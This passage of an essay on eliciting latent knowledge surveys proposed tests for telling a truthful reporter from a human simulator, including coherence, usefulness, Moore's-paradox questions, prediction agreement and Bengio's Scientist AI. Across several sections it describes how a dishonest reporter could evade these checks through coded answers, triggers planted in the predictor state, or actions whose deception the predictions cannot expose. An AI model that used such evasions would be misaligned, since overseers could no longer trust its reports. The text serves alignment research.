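Another proposal in the contest tried to catch the human simulator by penalizing reporters whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. In its example, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while a truthful reporter's answers barely change. A crude sampler would probably do badly under this penalty too, since small changes in the activations would keep changing which world it samples (own application).

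A small change is hard to define. The obvious measure, distance between the predictor's activations, could fail because a predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Inserting "not" would then barely change the list but greatly change the world it describes, so a truthful reporter's answers would jump more than a simulator's.

### Answers that another AI can use

Because a sampled world is hard to use, many entrants proposed a stronger requirement, that the reporter's answers be useful to a second AI. They would train this AI to do some task with the answers, most often guessing the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter if the answers help. If the second AI has limited computing power, it may be unable to work backwards from a randomly chosen world to the activations that produced it.

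However, the two systems could develop a code. On questions people can't answer, the reporter can give either a yes or a no, so it can use each answer to send one bit. True answers often carry less information. If tampering happens in 1% of scenes, the true answer to "did someone tamper with the camera?" carries only 0.08 bits on average (own calculation).

Coherence constraints help here. In the earlier example of ten sentences and their 45 conjunctions, the rule for conjunction cuts the longest possible message from 55 bits to 10 (own calculation). The Alignment Research Center likewise thought that consistency constraints could make such a code much harder to compute.

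Adding a requirement such as usefulness doesn't rule out a dishonest reporter, because the reporter can still send information through its choice of coherent world. Whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many facts open, including whether anyone tampered. But a reporter may not be able to encode information this way efficiently. The center called the assumption that it can a substantive additional one, and gave these proposals prizes partly because defeating them required that assumption. Coherence and usefulness together are therefore harder to satisfy dishonestly than either alone, though nobody has shown that honesty takes the least computation.

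### True, but nobody believes it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe it is raining", even though the sentence could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. It suggests a question that a truthful reporter can answer with yes but a simple human-belief reporter can't (own application).

The test asks for a sentence, for whether the person at the screen believes it, and for the combination of its truth and her disbelief. With the trusting person and a fake feed, the answers would be:

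| Sentence | Human-belief reporter | Truthful reporter |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has the diamond | 0.011 | about 1 |
| The person at the screen believes that a thief has it | 0 | 0 |
| A thief has it, and the person doesn't believe so | 0.011 | about 1 |

Suppose she believes a sentence when she gives it a probability of at least 0.9, and she always knows what she believes. Then she can't affirm "A, and I don't believe A". If she gave it 0.9, she would also give A at least 0.9, because a conjunction can't be more probable than its parts, and so she would believe A. She would know that she believes A, so she would give "I don't believe A" a probability of 0. The conjunction would then get 0 too, which contradicts the 0.9 (own derivation). She can still give such a sentence a middling probability. For a coin she hasn't seen, she gives 0.5 to "it landed heads, and I don't believe that it did".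 The test should therefore count only confident answers.

Logic doesn't require anyone to affirm a sentence of the form "A, and people don't believe A". A world where people believe everything true and nothing false is logically consistent. A reporter could put all its probability on such worlds, give every sentence of this form probability 0, and be perfectly coherent. We know from experience rather than logic that people make mistakes, so a test that requires a confident yes to at least one of these sentences adds something to coherence.

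An idealized human could still admit to being fallible. The trusting person gives each scene a 1.1% chance that a thief has fooled her. If the scenes are independent, she gives a probability of 0.67 to having been fooled in at least one of 100 scenes, and more than 0.9999 for 1,000 scenes (own calculation). Like the author in the preface paradox, she is confident that some of her beliefs are false but can't say which. She would therefore pass a test on the general claim that she has been fooled at least once, but unlike the truthful reporter, she would not name the scenes where it happened.

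The test also depends on whose beliefs the sentence mentions. Someone who knows that 8,051 isn't prime can readily say so and add that most people don't know it, so a reporter that simulates a well-informed person would pass a test about what most people believe. Researchers can catch this reporter only with a sentence about the beliefs of the person it simulates, and they may not know who that is.

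The world sampler passes the test anyway. With the trusting person's weights, it picks a theft with a fake feed in about 11 of every 1,000 scenes, and in those it confidently reports that a thief has the diamond and that she doesn't believe so. It picks the wrong scenes, but showing this requires opening the vaults. The test is more promising for choosing between two features that a model already stores, because there is no reason to expect a stored record of someone's beliefs to behave like a random sample from them.

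Researchers could instead look for signs of a simulated human in how the reporter works. Several entrants in the contest suggested training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and penalizing the reporter if this was easy. The other model could predict the answers people give when they are uncertain, or their estimates of how uncertain they are. The Alignment Research Center objected that training could produce a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers through calculations that are hard to adapt to another purpose. If simulating a human takes much less computation than honest translation, the scrambled version could also take less. A linear probe has little room for scrambling, so the objection applies mainly to trained reporters.

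### Agreement with predictions

The model's own predictions give another check. Let A be "the diamond is in the vault" and O be "tomorrow's inspection finds a diamond". Then

p(O) = p(O given A) × p(A) + p(O given not A) × p(not A).

This requirement takes p(O), the probability of an observation O, from the predictor's forecast rather than from the reporter. It would be an ordinary coherence constraint if the reporter supplied every number. Training rewards the predictor for forecasting observations correctly, so p(O) doesn't depend on what people believe.

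Suppose people judge that an inspection would find a diamond (O) with probability 0.99 if the diamond is there (A) and 0.01 if it isn't. The human-belief reporter gives A a probability of 0.989, which implies 0.979 for O. If the predictor gives O only 0.02, the difference is 0.96 and the penalty, which is the square of the difference, is about 0.92. A truthful reporter that gives A a probability of 0.01 implies 0.0198 for O, which almost matches the predictor's 0.02 (own calculation).

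A simulator can avoid this penalty because it can use the same forecast. The Alignment Research Center assumes a simulator that already predicts all the future video and gives the answer a person would reach after watching it. That person would see the inspector open an empty vault and conclude that the diamond is gone. In this case the check corrects the simulator's answer, but the simulator has to do more computation.

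This requirement does not help with a theft that is never discovered. The two sides of the equation differ by the error in p(A) multiplied by the difference between p(O given A) and p(O given not A). When those two probabilities differ by 0.98, as above, the penalty for the person's mistake is 0.92. If the thief leaves a replica good enough to reduce that difference to 0.01, the penalty is about 0.0001. With a perfect replica, the penalty is zero and the equation holds for any answer about the diamond (own calculation). A planner that looks for actions whose footage will look good for as long as anyone watches is in effect looking for cases where the predictions can't expose the lie.

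Rewarding answers for helping a person predict the footage can even favour the simulator. Suppose a thief has faked the feed, and the trusting person hasn't seen the footage yet. If a truthful reporter tells her only that the diamond is gone, she still thinks a visible theft is nine times as likely as a hidden one, so she gives the footage a 0.1 chance of showing a diamond. It does show one, so her squared error is 0.81. If the simulator tells her that the diamond is safe, she expects to see it and her error is 0 (own calculation). Telling her that the feed is fake would correct her prediction in the first case, but it wouldn't help with a trick that relies on physics she has no concept of. The Alignment Research Center makes the general point that a simulator answers as if the world works the way the human expects, so its answers suit someone who predicts on that basis.

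A more demanding version makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the reporter's answer to a chosen question, then reruns the later calculations. A person judges whether the reporter's new answers make sense together. For a truthful reporter, removing the diamond from the predictor's state should lead to an empty pedestal at the next inspection.

A dishonest reporter could get around this by checking one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates the human. If an edit has changed it, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human reasoning from that supposition. Inserting such an instruction takes a smaller change than realistically editing the predictor's knowledge, so the search for the smallest change selects it, and the answers that follow all look sensible.

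If the AI also acts, its actions are evidence about its beliefs. Suppose it protects the diamond, calling the police costs 5, and a call recovers a stolen diamond worth 100. Calling is worthwhile only if the probability of a theft is above 0.05. If the AI calls while its reporter gives a probability of 0.011, the reporter doesn't match the AI's decisions (own example). But this inference requires the right assumption about the AI's goal. An AI that doesn't care about the diamond won't call whether or not it believes there was a theft, and one that is helping the thief has a reason to behave as if nothing had happened.

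### Marks of the model's own knowledge

Agreement with predictions is one proposed criterion for whether a belief is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues searched for such a criterion without success, but thought that a better understanding of how models recall facts could be a step towards finding one.

One possible requirement is stability across prompts. Farquhar and colleagues ran the searches on TruthfulQA with three prompts. One asked only whether an answer was true or false, another introduced a Professor Smith who takes questions literally and ignores common myths, and the third kept the instructions but left out the professor. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, though the differences were less consistent on other models. The researchers argue that if the searches were detecting knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally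 shouldn't matter.

Requiring stable answers would rule out some wrong features, but it wouldn't identify the model's own beliefs, because the opinions of a well-informed person are just as stable across prompts. A model's own beliefs might also change with the context, which is consistent with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in long conversations. If so, the requirement would reject the right feature.

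Burns considered another way to identify the model's beliefs when the search also finds what a misaligned AI would say. The two features differ exactly where the misaligned AI lies. Burns hypothesized that researchers could make the simulated AI's lies deliberate, so that its representations would encode when it was lying. The disagreements should then be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones, which would let researchers identify the feature that represents the model's beliefs.

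However, the person at the screen isn't lying, and this reverses the test. She doesn't know that the footage is fake, so a simulation of her doesn't show which scenes she is mistaken about. A model that knows about the thief has the information to predict when she will be fooled, so disagreements would be easier to predict from the honest side (own derivation). Someone using this test would have to know in advance whether the other candidate was lying or mistaken.

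### Facts and statements that someone made

A more recent proposal changes the training data so that a model represents facts and claims differently. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, described Scientist AI, a system that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is trying to build. Its predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, an automated process rewrites the data into two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems appear as plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what and when. A web page claiming that the earth is flat thus becomes a true statement that its writer made that claim.

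A researcher could then ask "is the diamond in the vault?" in the factual form, and separately ask what a person would say. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this distinction leaves the predictor with no incentive to imitate undesirable text in its data.

Most human writing would fall into the second form, so the predictor would see few plain facts outside science and mathematics. To address this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also requires the predictor to estimate whether X is true whenever it explains why someone said X. Suppose X has a prior probability of 0.5, and a source says X with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Three independent sources who say X raise its probability to 0.989. If all three only watched the same screen, they may be worth no more than one source, which raises it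 to 0.82 (own example). The predictor has to work out why people said X, which is different from repeating X.

The target of this training is a coherent set of probabilities, reached by starting with broad weights on possible worlds and conditioning on the data. One builds an idealized human simulator the same way, but the simulator has only the evidence and ideas available to the person at the screen, while the predictor conditions on the entire dataset and can consider explanations that no human has thought of. If training reached its target, the factual answers would be the best estimates the system has. But Bengio and colleagues don't intend to start from an existing language model, so this would be a new kind of model and not a reporter for current ones. They also set out requirements for the rewriting process without giving a finished algorithm.

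The factual form could also come to mean "what people accept as fact", because people decide which records count as facts and write what they believe. Suppose people are right about 95% of claims, and each statement they make matches their belief 90% of the time. If the model had only one hidden variable for each claim, reading it as "people believe X" would predict 90% of statements, and reading it as "X is true" would predict 86%. Measurements favour the truth reading. If instruments are right 99% of the time, the truth reading predicts 99% of measurements and the belief reading about 94% (own calculation). So the outcome could depend on how much of the data is measurements. A model with room for both variables could predict both statements and measurements well, but something would still have to determine which variable the factual form refers to.

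Bengio and colleagues expect the truth reading to fit the evidence best because facts cause most of people's beliefs. A single fact about a chemical can explain what many unconnected people say about it, and a variable with some other meaning would fit the rest of the evidence less well. They present this as an assumption to test. They propose comparing pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a statement, and checking that the answers survive paraphrase and translation and respect entailment and contradiction. An idealized human's answers would pass the checks on paraphrase and logic. The paired questions are closer to Moore's sentences, since they can show that the system distinguishes "X" from "someone said X". To show that it also distinguishes "X" from "careful people would accept X", researchers need cases where they know that careful people are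 wrong.

The proposal would be only a partial solution. In his talk, Bengio said that the system might answer "unknown" to something it knows, but that its confident answers would be trustworthy given enough data and computation. That could be enough for safety if people take only actions that the system is confident are safe. But it would still require ruling out errors like the deceived human's, because a deceived human is confident in a wrong answer.

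The 2026 paper defines that error using a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1, the system fails on a question when it answers above 0.95 but the ideal probability is below 0.9, or when it answers below 0.05 but the ideal is above 0.1. A system that gave "the diamond is present" a probability of 0.989 when its data implied a theft would fail. Bengio and colleagues argue that such failures become vanishingly rare as computation grows, but their argument covers a given distribution of questions and excludes adversarial queries. A planner that searches for actions the system will approve could select the cases where it still fails.

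They also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements, so they don't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. When someone asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the meanings of the hidden variables might drift. He suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's output, which could show whether "diamond" still means diamond. But an ordinary language model learns from human writing, so where people are wrong, a drift towards human belief could pass this check.
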